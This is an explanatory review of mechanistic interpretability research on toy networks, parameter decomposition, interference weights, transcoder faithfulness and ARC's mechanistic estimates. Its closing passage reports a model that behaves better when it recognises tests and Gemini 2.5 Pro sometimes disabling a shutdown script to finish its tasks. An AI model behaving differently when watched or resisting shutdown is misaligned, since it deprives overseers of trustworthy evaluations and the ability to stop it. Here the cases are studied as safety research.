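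The output weights are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.996. A pseudoinverse is the nearest equivalent of an inverse for a matrix that has none, and here it turns a pattern over 50 neurons into the best estimate of the 100 features. Because the codewords overlap so little, the estimate of each feature depends mostly on the neurons in its own codeword.

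To test whether the codeword identifies the feature, the researchers took the activations that feature i produced and placed them on the neurons in feature j's codeword. For every pair of features with codewords of the same length, the largest output was feature j. The feature the network outputs therefore depends on which neurons are active, not on the small differences among their activations.

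These findings suggest a very short description of the network:

- input weight = a if the neuron is in the feature's codeword, and b otherwise
- output weights = c × the pseudoinverse of the input weights

With the best values of a, b and c, the loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network. The description also needs the list of codewords, which is much longer than these three numbers. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore tried codewords unrelated to the trained network.

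| Codewords | Input weights | Output weights | Loss relative to trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 5 neurons each | Two values | Pseudoinverse | 1.90 |
| Same, with equal use of every neuron | Two values | Pseudoinverse | 1.67 |
| Same, with overlaps reduced | Two values | Pseudoinverse | 1.12 |
| Trained | Two values | Pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
| Trained | Two values | Trained freely | 1.06 |
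| Trained | Any values | Pseudoinverse | 1.05 |

A designed code did as well as the learned one as long as it used every neuron equally often and kept the overlaps small, so the particular codewords matter little. The researchers built a working network from their explanation, which is a stronger test of it than removing parts of the trained network.

The last 13% is harder to explain. The large input weights vary, and forcing them to be equal makes the network worse. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for about 67% of the variation. Yet when the researchers designed a code with every neuron in the same number of codewords, the best weights varied almost as much. They also cannot explain why the output weights differ slightly from the pseudoinverse.

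Restoring the random embedding did not change the solution, so the problem with the original toy was the residual connection. A network ten times as large, with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, also spread its error fairly evenly, but the researchers did not check whether it used the same kind of code.

### Codes in other trained networks

Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, trained a small ReLU network to report which few items from a large vocabulary were present in its input. Unlike the previous network, it did not have to reproduce the items' strengths. A Bloom filter is a standard data structure for this problem. It assigns each item a few positions in a row of switches, turns on the switches for every item in the set, and reports an item as present if all its switches are on. Suppose three items have the switches {1, 4}, {2, 4} and {1, 2}. If only the first two are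 present, switches 1, 2 and 4 are on, so the filter wrongly reports the third as present too. Such mistakes are rare if each item uses a small fraction of the switches and the sets are small.

Gibson's network gave each item a sparse binary code, approximately combined the codes of the items present, and computed its outputs from the result. This explanation has nearly the same gaps as the one for the ReLU network: the large weights are not uniform, the output weights deviate from a pseudoinverse, and the trained network does better than the designed ones. The two networks had different tasks but both used sparse binary codes, which is some evidence that training tends to find such codes when a ReLU layer has too few neurons.

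Training does not always find sparse weights. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies the task of computing every pairwise AND, describes a trained network with binary but dense weights, so each neuron responds to many inputs. Freezing the first layer at random values still led to a similar pattern of output weights. The binary weights reduced the loss only by a constant factor, and according to the paper, such tidy weights are unlikely to appear outside toy models. These results support the broader claim by Hänni and colleagues that random layers can compute ANDs, but they do not support their sparse construction.

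### Splitting the weights into parts

Braun and colleagues had built the compressed-computation toy to test a new method, parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into parts that should each carry out one piece of its computation. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders, by contrast, are used to look for structure in activations.

In the five-feature network from the superposition experiments, for example, the weight matrix W has two rows and five columns, one column for each feature. When only feature 3 is active, the network uses only the third column, so a natural candidate for the mechanism of feature 3 is W with its other columns set to zero. The five matrices of this kind add up to W. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, can split W into at most two parts because W has only two rows.

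Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, starts with many parts, each the size of the whole network, and trains them with three losses:

- The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the sum of the parts and the network's weights.
- For the minimality loss, the method estimates from gradients how much each part affects the output on a given input. It then runs the network with only the most influential parts and penalises any change in the output.
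- The simplicity loss penalises parts that involve more directions or layers than necessary.

On the five-feature network, the method found the five expected matrices. Their columns had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to those of W but were about 11% too short. This result took some adjustment, and the method was more reliable on a network with 40 features and 10 dimensions. On the compressed-computation network, it found a part for each of the 100 inputs that used the same neurons as the original network, although some parts also helped slightly to compute the output for a second input. A version with two layers of 25 neurons gave similar results with more mistakes of this kind.

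The later discovery about the residual connection makes the success on the last two networks harder to interpret. The method found parts that matched the weights. But Braun and colleagues had taken it as ground truth that the network computed 100 separate functions, and its low loss turned out to depend on cancelling noise. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use their own network, whose mechanism they mostly understand, for a new test.

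#### From toys to a language model

The first method would need 1,000 times the memory for 1,000 parts, because each part was as large as the original network. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one parts, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. A second network estimates how important each part is for a given input, from 0 to 1. Training then weakens the unimportant parts by random amounts and requires the output to stay the same.

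Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, explain why it isn't enough to remove all the unimportant parts together. Suppose one part adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both look unimportant, but removing either one alone changes the answer. They therefore require the output to survive every combination of removals. Random sampling can miss the harmful combinations, so their own method, adversarial parameter decomposition, also searches for them. It has five loss terms:

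| Loss term | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Change in output when unimportant parts are weakened at random | Parts rated unimportant should be safe to remove |
| The same, with the most harmful weakening the search can find | As above, for combinations that random sampling misses |
| Total importance | Few parts should be needed for each input |
| Extra penalty on parts that are often important | A part should not combine several unrelated mechanisms |
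| Size of the difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts | The parts should add up to the network |

The second and fourth terms are the main additions to the stochastic method. Earlier work with these methods had identified induction heads in a toy transformer and split a single layer of GPT-2 small. Bushnaq and colleagues applied the new method to all 24 attention and MLP weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

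About 10,000 parts ended up in use, and an average of 205 had some importance at each token. Many parts responded to recognisable kinds of text, and parts in the attention layers often spanned several heads. The next table shows the model's loss when it runs on the parts. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Parts | Loss | Equivalent training |
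|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The differences in loss are small, but they correspond to a substantial decline in performance. A model that runs only on the parts the method identifies as important performs about as well as the original did after an eighth of its training. The researchers compare this with an autoencoder for one layer of GPT-4, which reduced that model's performance to the equivalent of 10% of its training, but the comparison is not very informative because the two models differ so much in size.

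The new method balanced accuracy against the number of active parts better than transcoders trained in the usual way. This advantage disappeared when the transcoders were trained for the same goal, though they then did worse on goals they had not been trained for. Bushnaq and colleagues also used the parts to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions, which showed that the parts affect behaviour. Some parts still seemed to serve two unrelated purposes, depending on whether their input was positive or negative.

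The method does worst on its central requirement. When the researchers searched for a harmful way to weaken the unimportant parts, the model's output probabilities differed from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 search steps. After 160 steps the divergence was 25, which means the output had little in common with the original. The researchers argue that complete resistance to such searches would be undesirable, but it is unclear how much resistance a correct decomposition should have. A toy network with a known mechanism could help answer that, since researchers could run the same search on the correct parts and see how far the output changes.

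## Misleading weights and unfaithful replacements, from 2025

Parameter decomposition starts from a network's weights, whereas the more common way to look for a circuit is to find features first, with an autoencoder or a transcoder, and then use the weights to work out how one feature affects another. In the summer of 2025, two notes from Anthropic used toy models to show how this more common method can go wrong. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) showed that the weight between two features can be large even though the connection serves no purpose. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) showed that a transcoder can reproduce a layer's output by a different mechanism. Both notes are meant to be read like preliminary experiments presented at a lab meeting.

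### Interference weights

A virtual weight measures how strongly one feature in a transformer affects another. The transformer doesn't store this number, so researchers have to calculate it from the direction in which the first feature writes to the shared space and the direction from which the second reads.

Suppose a network has to copy three features through a two-dimensional space and gives them the unit vectors d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.8, 0.6) and d₃ = (−0.6, 0.8) as directions. The virtual weights are the dot products of these directions.

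| | To output 1 | To output 2 | To output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From feature 1 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| From feature 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| From feature 3 | −0.6 | 0 | 1 |

Only the three 1s are useful. If training could set all nine weights directly, it would make the other six zero. But someone who read each weight in this table as the effect of one feature on another would wrongly conclude that feature 1 strongly promotes feature 2 and suppresses feature 3.

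When only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the weight of 0.8 causes a false reading of 0.8 for feature 2. With a ReLU at the output, the weight of −0.6 causes an error only when features 1 and 3 are active together. Useless or harmful weights like these are called interference weights.

With only three features, the network could space the directions 120° apart, which makes every overlap negative. But among more than 2m directions in m dimensions, at least one pair must overlap positively, so a network with more than 2m features must have some positive interference weights.

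### A small network that imitates a larger one

Olah and colleagues began with the network from the 2022 superposition experiments, which computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The earlier work studied the columns of W as feature directions, while the new note treats U = WᵀW as a table of virtual weights. Ideally, U would have 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

They trained two copies, each with 100 features and 20 dimensions, from different random starts. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in 2023 when they compared two language models, which suggests those models had interference weights too.

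If useful weights were always larger, researchers could simply ignore the small ones. In the 2023 language model, however, useful and apparently useless weights overlapped in size. To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues needed a harder task. They made a larger network to imitate:

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

Here x and y each have 128 entries, and every entry of v is −0.1. The matrix A connects features only within eight groups of 16, and only about 10% of the possible connections within each group exist. The small network has to produce the same outputs through 16 dimensions:

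h = W_down x, y′ = ReLU(W_up h + b)

Its virtual weights are U = W_up W_down. Only about 205 of this matrix's 16,384 entries correspond to a connection in A. The others should all be zero, but many are nonzero.

#### Telling the two kinds apart

One definition of interference is the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value. If the ideal weight is 1 and the observed one is 1.2, the interference is 0.2. The other definition depends on how the loss changes when a researcher sets one virtual weight to zero. The weight counts as useful if the loss rises, and as interference if the loss falls or stays the same. Under this definition, the whole weight of 1.2 would probably be useful.

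Both definitions take far too much computation to apply to every weight in a large model, since 10 million features would have 100 trillion pairs. Olah and colleagues therefore used the toy model to test substitutes that need less computation. The simplest is the size of the weight. Expected residual attribution multiplies the weight by how active its source is, on average, when its target is active too. A third measure puts more emphasis on effects on strongly active targets, and a fourth counts how often the two features are active together. These measures missed many of the useful weights but captured much more of their total benefit, so the weights they missed tended to matter less.

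The note concludes that interference weights occur in toy models and probably in real ones, that toy models can be used to compare ways of detecting them, and that much remains to be tried. It also suggests that alignment researchers could probably ignore interference, since it is essentially noise, but adds that this claim needs serious scrutiny.

An appendix describes a problem for parameter decomposition. Suppose two features share one dimension in opposite directions, and the network has to double both, which it can do with a single weight of 2. A method whose parts must add up to the network's weights cannot give each feature its own part with a weight of 2, because the total would be 4. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested whether parameter decomposition separates real connections from interference in a network where the interference is known.

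#### A replication

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the harder toy in *Matryoshka attribution*. They could reliably reproduce its behaviour only by freezing W_down at random values, so the original result may depend on training details missing from the note.

They also pointed out that removing weights one at a time misses interactions between them, such as two weights that cancel each other out. Their method gives every virtual weight a score. At each training step, it picks a random number k, mostly suppresses all but the k highest-scoring weights, and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. The resulting ranking identified the connections in A much better than the low-compute measures did. When they removed the lowest-ranked weights, the loss fell below that of the complete network, which is direct evidence that some of these weights were harmful.

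### Interference in a trained language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for the same thing in a transformer trained on English text and code. The model has one layer, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons and a 256-dimensional residual stream, with 2.9 million parameters in total. They left out the normalisation steps that most transformers have, so that every virtual weight would be a fixed product of matrices.

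They replaced the MLP with a transcoder that has 4,096 latents and kept the transcoder's error as a separate correction. They calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, latents and output logits, including those that pass through the attention heads. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the logits is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect this weight has on the prediction makes the prediction worse. This example is especially convincing because the direct path connects two known tokens, so it doesn't depend on whether the transcoder found the right features.

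#### Measuring each weight's effect

Turner and colleagues call the average rise in loss when they remove a weight its helpfulness. For a weight that feeds a logit directly, the calculation is simple. Suppose the weight adds c to the logit of a token that the model gives probability q. Removing it changes the loss by

ln(1 − q(1 − e⁻ᶜ)), plus c if that token is the correct one

If c = 2 and q = 0.01, removing the weight lowers the loss by about 0.009 when the token is wrong and raises it by about 1.99 when the token is right. So the weight is worth having if the token is right at least once in about 230 such cases. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so the researchers took a random sample of weights and averaged each one's effect across a billion tokens.

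They also used effectiveness, a measure that takes less compute and estimates how much a weight changes the output probabilities, for better or worse. For a weight w from an input token to the logit of an output token with probability q, it is the average of ½w²q(1 − q) over the positions where the input token occurs, multiplied by how often that token occurs. Before multiplying by frequency, a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million gives about 0.0000045, while a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 gives 0.08. The smaller weight has about 18,000 times the effect because the larger one favours a token to which the rest of the model gives almost no probability, as happened with "utions".

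#### Helpful and harmful weights of every size

Turner and colleagues found helpful and harmful weights across the whole range of magnitudes. For a latent that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were helpful and predicted Chinese punctuation and pieces of Chinese characters. For another latent that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, the largest weights pointed to Arabic script and were useless or harmful.

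Effectiveness was a better guide to whether a weight was helpful or harmful. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and in each family the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. At moderate effectiveness, however, helpful and harmful weights were mixed together.

Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But in a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, and their total benefit was about 13 times the total harm done by the harmful weights. An estimated 2.43% of the weights would preserve 90% of the benefit, which is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

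#### What carried over from the toy

The study confirms that interference weights occur in a trained transformer and that, as in the harder toy model, size does not reliably identify them. The measures that take little compute also worked fairly well in the transformer. Expected attribution gave results similar to those from effectiveness, a measure that picks out the most helpful weights.

The hope that removing interference would leave a small set of useful weights was not met in the language model. About one virtual weight in 80 had a counterpart in the larger network in the toy model, whereas nearly half were helpful in the language model, and the effectiveness values showed no gap between useful and useless weights. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder latents are the wrong units and that the same model might look sparse in others, such as parts of speech. Alternatively,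 predicting text may require a great many small adjustments, in which case no choice of units would help much.

Two of the toy model's results remain untested in the language model. Nobody knows a language model's ideal weights, so the researchers could use only the definition based on loss. They also did not remove all the harmful weights at once to see whether the loss falls as it did in the toy. Some of the harmful weights may not be due to superposition. The model trained on only about 98 million tokens and was still improving when training stopped, so longer training might have corrected them.

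*Circuit Insights* (2025) gives a possible example from a deeper model. The tokens with the strongest weights to one transcoder latent were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which were unrelated to the latent's behaviour. On an actual prompt, the word "all" contributed most to activating it. The paper did not measure how these weights affect the loss, so it is unclear whether they are interference in the sense used here.

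### A transcoder that memorises

Three of the six families of virtual weights in the tiny language model begin or end at transcoder latents. These weights describe the model itself only if the transcoder works the same way as the MLP it replaces. Olah built a toy model in which the transcoder works differently from the MLP.

The layer to be explained outputs the absolute value of each input, computed as yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ) with two neurons per input. Most inputs are zero, and the rest are spread evenly between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this layer easily found the right solution, with one latent for each neuron.

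Olah then made one particular input appear repeatedly in the transcoder's training data: r = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The layer being imitated did not change and had no special mechanism for r. But the transcoder learned a latent that was active on r and produced the whole answer for it:

r × ReLU(λ r·x − b)

With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, this latent has the value 1 on r and correctly outputs (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). It activates only when the first three inputs add up to more than 2, which rarely happens except on r. The latents for the first three inputs also stopped activating on r.

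The sparsity penalty favours this because the transcoder can handle r with one active latent instead of three. Whether the extra latent appeared depended on the product of the penalty's strength and the share of the data made up of repeats. One formed when r was 5% of the data. The output on r is correct, so the reconstruction error does not reveal the problem, but a researcher who looked at the latents would wrongly conclude that the layer had memorised r.

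#### Comparing how the outputs respond

If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.1, the real layer's output becomes (1.1, 1, 1), because each output depends only on its own input. The memorising latent instead gives (1.1, 1.1, 1.1).

The Jacobian is a table of how much each output responds to a tiny change in each input. Olah's remedy, Jacobian matching, penalises the transcoder during training for the squared difference between its Jacobian and the layer's. On r, the relevant part of the layer's Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, whereas the memorising latent's has 1s in all nine places, so the penalty is 6. Calculating whole Jacobians would take a lot of compute in a large model, but moving the input slightly in random directions during training gives an estimate of the penalty.

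In the toy, the penalty removed the memorising latent, but the latents for the first three inputs remained slightly distorted. Olah describes two problems with the penalty. First, a transcoder can lower it without becoming more faithful, by giving some latents large weights and very negative biases so that they affect the Jacobian while hardly being active. Second, if the original layer is in superposition, its Jacobian contains interference, which a transcoder should not copy. A feature spread over ten neurons might produce one large component in the Jacobian and nine small ones unrelated to the feature.

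Jacobian matching also cannot distinguish two mechanisms that compute the same function. The two-neuron and three-neuron networks for |x₁ − x₂| in the second section give the same output for all positive inputs, so their Jacobians are the same there. The penalty works on r because the memorising latent gives wrong answers on nearby inputs.

### Tests in larger models

The closest test in larger models measures how well a transcoder's Jacobian matches the MLP layer's, but does not look for memorised inputs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares publicly available transcoders with the MLP layers of Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. In layer 22 of the 4-billion-parameter model, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was only about 0.3.

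The transcoders could not have scored 1, because a few dozen active latents cannot reproduce the full Jacobian of a layer with 10,240 neurons. A fairer comparison is with the MLP's own most active neurons, using the same number of neurons as the transcoder had active latents. In late layers, these neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders, and even the best possible approximation of that size would have scored only slightly higher than these neurons.

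Nearly all of the agreement came from latents that closely matched a single neuron in both their input and output directions. The remaining latents scored only about 0.05 by themselves. They were also less likely to reappear in a transcoder trained from another random start. Of a million latents, only about 22,000 had a close match in the second transcoder, and roughly half of these corresponded to single neurons.

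The other latents can still be informative. Many of those in Gemma 3 4B detect particular pairs of words, which single neurons almost never do. But Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents such features. They measured only responses to tiny changes, so larger interventions might give different results.

#### Skipping a step

Cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to the outputs of several later layers, may be unfaithful in another way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network's first layer computes the two XORs, and the second checks whether both are true. The transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs but never activated a latent in the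 second layer. Instead, eight latents in the first layer served as a lookup table that supplied both the intermediate results and the final answer. Transcoders trained on each layer separately kept the two steps.

Common sparsity penalties encourage this shortcut. If a latent writes equally strongly to four layers, the penalty is only √4 = 2 times as large as for one layer, while using four separate latents would make it four times as large.

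The paper also reports signs of the same problem in language models. Gemma 2 2B completes the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from the MIT software licence with "sell". In the cross-layer transcoder, the model appears to look up a memorised text. In separate transcoders for each layer, general features for lists of present-tense verbs appear to contribute to the answer. Changing these features made the model predict "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence, so the model seems to have a general mechanism that the cross-layer transcoder missed. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related pattern in two cross-layer transcoders, where latents that wrote more to later layers bore less resemblance to any single neuron.

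None of this shows how much of the licence the model has memorised, because the model's true mechanism is unknown. A closer equivalent of Olah's experiment would be to repeat a passage many times in a transcoder's training data, but not in the language model's, and check whether the transcoder develops a latent for that passage alone.

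## Full explanation of small networks and the dispute over its value, from late 2025

The explanations in earlier sections all leave something out. Even the formula that Nanda and colleagues found for modular addition accounts for only 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Researchers who want to explain a network completely need a way to tell when they have finished. One proposal is to judge an explanation by how well someone can use it to work out the network's accuracy without running the network on many inputs. Very few networks have an explanation that passes this test, and researchers disagree about whether that is a reason to put more or less work into small networks.

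### Proving that a network is accurate

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had one attention head and no MLP layer. A computer can try all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy.

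The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the input is [49, 49, 50, 49], the 50 receives 3.4/(3.4 + 3) = 53% of the attention and the three 49s share 47%, so 50 gets the highest score.

Trying every input proves how accurate a network is, but it requires no understanding of the network, and each extra number in the list multiplies the number of inputs by 64. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs that use the mechanism. Each proof combines a calculation on the network's weights with a mathematical argument that the result can never exceed the true accuracy. A proof's length is roughly the number of operations in its calculation. Where the explanation doesn't cover part of the network, the calculation has to assume the worst case. In effect, it replaces unexplained activations with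 the values that would reduce accuracy most, whereas mean ablation replaces them with averages.

The first shortcut works because an attention head's output is a weighted average. For example, if the network is right on all inputs made from 50, 7 and 12 and all inputs made from 50, 7 and 30, it must also be right on the input 50, 12, 30, 7. Shorter proofs also use the finding that attention to a number depends almost entirely on its size.

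| Proof | Accuracy guaranteed | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion | 1 billion |
| Check three numbers at a time | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Use the whole explanation | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Same, without the averaging step | 34.9% | 2 million | 8,000 |

The last column estimates how many free parameters someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour if the explanation were right. Proofs that use more understanding of the network are shorter but guarantee less.

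The averaging step in the table can prevent a proof from understating a network's accuracy. Suppose two parts of a network depend on the same number y. One adds 10 to the right answer's lead when y is small and nothing when y is large, and the other does the opposite. The lead is always 10, but a proof that takes the worst case for each part separately guarantees only 0 + 0 = 0. If the proof first moves the second part's average for each y into the first part, it guarantees the full 10.

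Gross and colleagues also found signs that a more faithful explanation gives a better guarantee for the same amount of work. Some proofs treat the table of attention scores as a single pattern, which is a close approximation because the main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. Networks whose scores were closer to a single pattern tended to get higher guarantees, but the relationship was loose, with an R² of 0.41 for the type of proof that showed it most clearly.

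The main obstacle was noise. The attention table is a product of several matrices, each consisting of a simple pattern plus a small remainder with no structure that anyone could identify. A proof has to allow for the remainders combining in the most harmful way. For example, a hundred unrelated errors of ±1 typically add up to about 10, but a proof must allow for 100 unless it can rule that out. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

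### From proofs to estimates

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded this work, wants to replace the worst case with a best estimate. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification by writing explanations in mathematics instead of ordinary language. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) set out to apply the idea to a network that finds the largest of several numbers. The goal was to estimate the average probability the network gives to the right answer.

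In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks that it wants other researchers to try to explain. They are recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC treats an explanation of a network as a "mechanistic estimate" of its loss or accuracy, meaning one deduced from the network's structure. Running the network on a thousand random inputs and counting the mistakes doesn't give a mechanistic estimate, because it generalises from examples. A mechanistic estimate can be very crude. For example, if a network chooses among ten options, someone could estimate its accuracy at 10% without looking at its weights.

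ARC judges these estimates in two ways, one of which is to compare their error with that of random sampling using the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method, given suitable hints about the network, can always do at least as well as sampling.

The other is surprise accounting, which measures coincidences in bits. A fact that had a one in two chance of being true counts as 1 bit, and a fact that had a 1 in 2,048 chance counts as 11. The total includes the surprise of the facts that the explanation relies on, plus any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy once the explanation is known. Training selects an unlikely set of weights, and ARC measures this selection in bits too. It considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of selection. An explanation that only lists thousands of correct answers would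 fail, because each answer adds to the total surprise.

### A network with ten parameters

ARC has spent most of its time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The network reads one number x at a time and updates its hidden neurons h:

h′ = ReLU(Wh + ux)

After the last number, it multiplies h by a matrix V to get one logit for each position. For a list of two numbers, ARC built a perfect network by hand, with two hidden neurons:

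u = (1, −1), W = [−1 1; 1 −1], V = [1 −1; −1 1]

(A semicolon separates the rows of each matrix.)

| Step | Input (3, 1) | Input (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons after the first number | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Multiply by W | (−3, 3) | (−1, 1) |
| Add u times the second number | (−2, 2) | (2, −2) |
| Apply the ReLU | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Logits | (−2, 2) | (2, −2) |

The network selects the position of the 1, which is second in (3, 1) and first in (1, 3). Its final hidden values are the same two numbers as in the second section's network for computing |x₁ − x₂|, but in the opposite order. That network adds them and loses the sign of the difference, while this one subtracts them, so the sign determines its answer.

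The trained version has the same pattern of signs but less tidy weights, and it makes about one mistake in 13,000. ARC showed that the second logit minus the first always has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and both coefficients are positive. The coefficients take different values in six regions of the plane. In four regions, the network is right as long as the correct coefficient is larger. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, so the coefficients there need to be almost equal. In the trained network, they differ by about 1 part in 2,048.

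This is enough to calculate the error rate. If the coefficients differ by a small fraction ε, the line where the logits are equal is tilted away from x₀ = x₁ by ε/2 radians. The network is wrong in the two thin wedges between these lines, which together cover an angle of ε out of 2π. ARC's input distribution makes every direction equally likely, so the error rate is ε/(2π). Here ε is 1/2,048, which gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. Sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to do as well.

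| What ARC checked | Surprise |
|---|---|
| Signs of the 10 parameters, and whether each of the 4 weights in W is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which coefficient is larger in 4 regions | 4 bits |
| That the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2,048 in 2 regions | 22 bits |
| Total | 40 bits |

ARC says that 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of selection in training, because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. ARC did not measure the selection directly, so its claim of full understanding rests partly on judgement.

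### Where the explanations run out

The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so checking them one at a time soon becomes impractical. For lists of three numbers, ARC studied a network with 32 parameters and 98.5% accuracy. ARC used approximate symmetries between regions to reduce the number of checks, and its estimates were about as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than for the smaller one. From the analysis, ARC also learned how to build a version by hand with 99.99% accuracy.

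The next network that ARC studied closely has 16 hidden neurons and 432 parameters, and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Here the researchers looked for features. They found that neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far:

new neuron 2 ≈ ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)

new neuron 4 ≈ ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
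|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Neuron 2 holds the previous maximum, and neuron 4 holds how far the latest number exceeded it. Neuron 7 uses their sum to compute how far the latest number falls below the maximum. Neuron 6 does the same with a maximum that excludes the second-latest number, and neuron 1 does so with a maximum that excludes the third-latest.

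These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful because the smallest of them is the second-largest number. In the list 2, 5, 3, leaving out the 5 gives a maximum of 3, while leaving out either of the others gives 5. ARC built a network with 22 hidden neurons that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is 99% accurate.

The trained network has only 16 neurons, so it can't use exactly this design. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that ARC could not untangle. ARC also could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-built network. The descriptions of the five neurons are approximate, and ARC has no account of how the errors combine. It therefore has no good mechanistic estimate of this network's accuracy.

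ARC has challenged other researchers to produce one that matches sampling. This is hard because sampling is accurate with little computation. One run of the network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so running it on 10,000 random inputs takes about 29 million and estimates the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. A single estimate might be that close by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered networks.

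Nobody appears to have met the challenge. One reader of ARC's post found that the inputs to four of the neurons closely follow a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far (R² = 0.992). The weights in this sum depend on how long ago the maximum appeared, and the reader could only partly explain how the network produces them. In another attempt, Keane described the hidden state as moving along a spiral, and the output weights as converting its angle into a position in the list. He also found that the set of active ReLUs is quite stable after a large input, so the later steps can be combined into one linear operation. ARC replied to this work that an estimate could use such patterns only if they were deduced from the weights, not just observed.

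The difficulty comes partly from how ARC defines an explanation. Knowing what every neuron does may not be enough to calculate how often the network fails, and it may not be necessary either. ARC expects to rely on algorithms whose results people may not find illuminating. It describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic but "perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

### Whether complete explanations are worth pursuing

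A month before ARC released AlgZoo, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had helped reverse-engineer the modular addition network. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he had already said he had lost hope that the field would fully reverse-engineer AI models.

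The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, picks a measurable task on current models as a proxy for it, and tries the simplest methods first. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They learned that the original result was misleading without needing a complete explanation of the model.

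In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The DeepMind team read its written reasoning and concluded that the model was confused by conflicting instructions. Once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The team never had to look at its activations.

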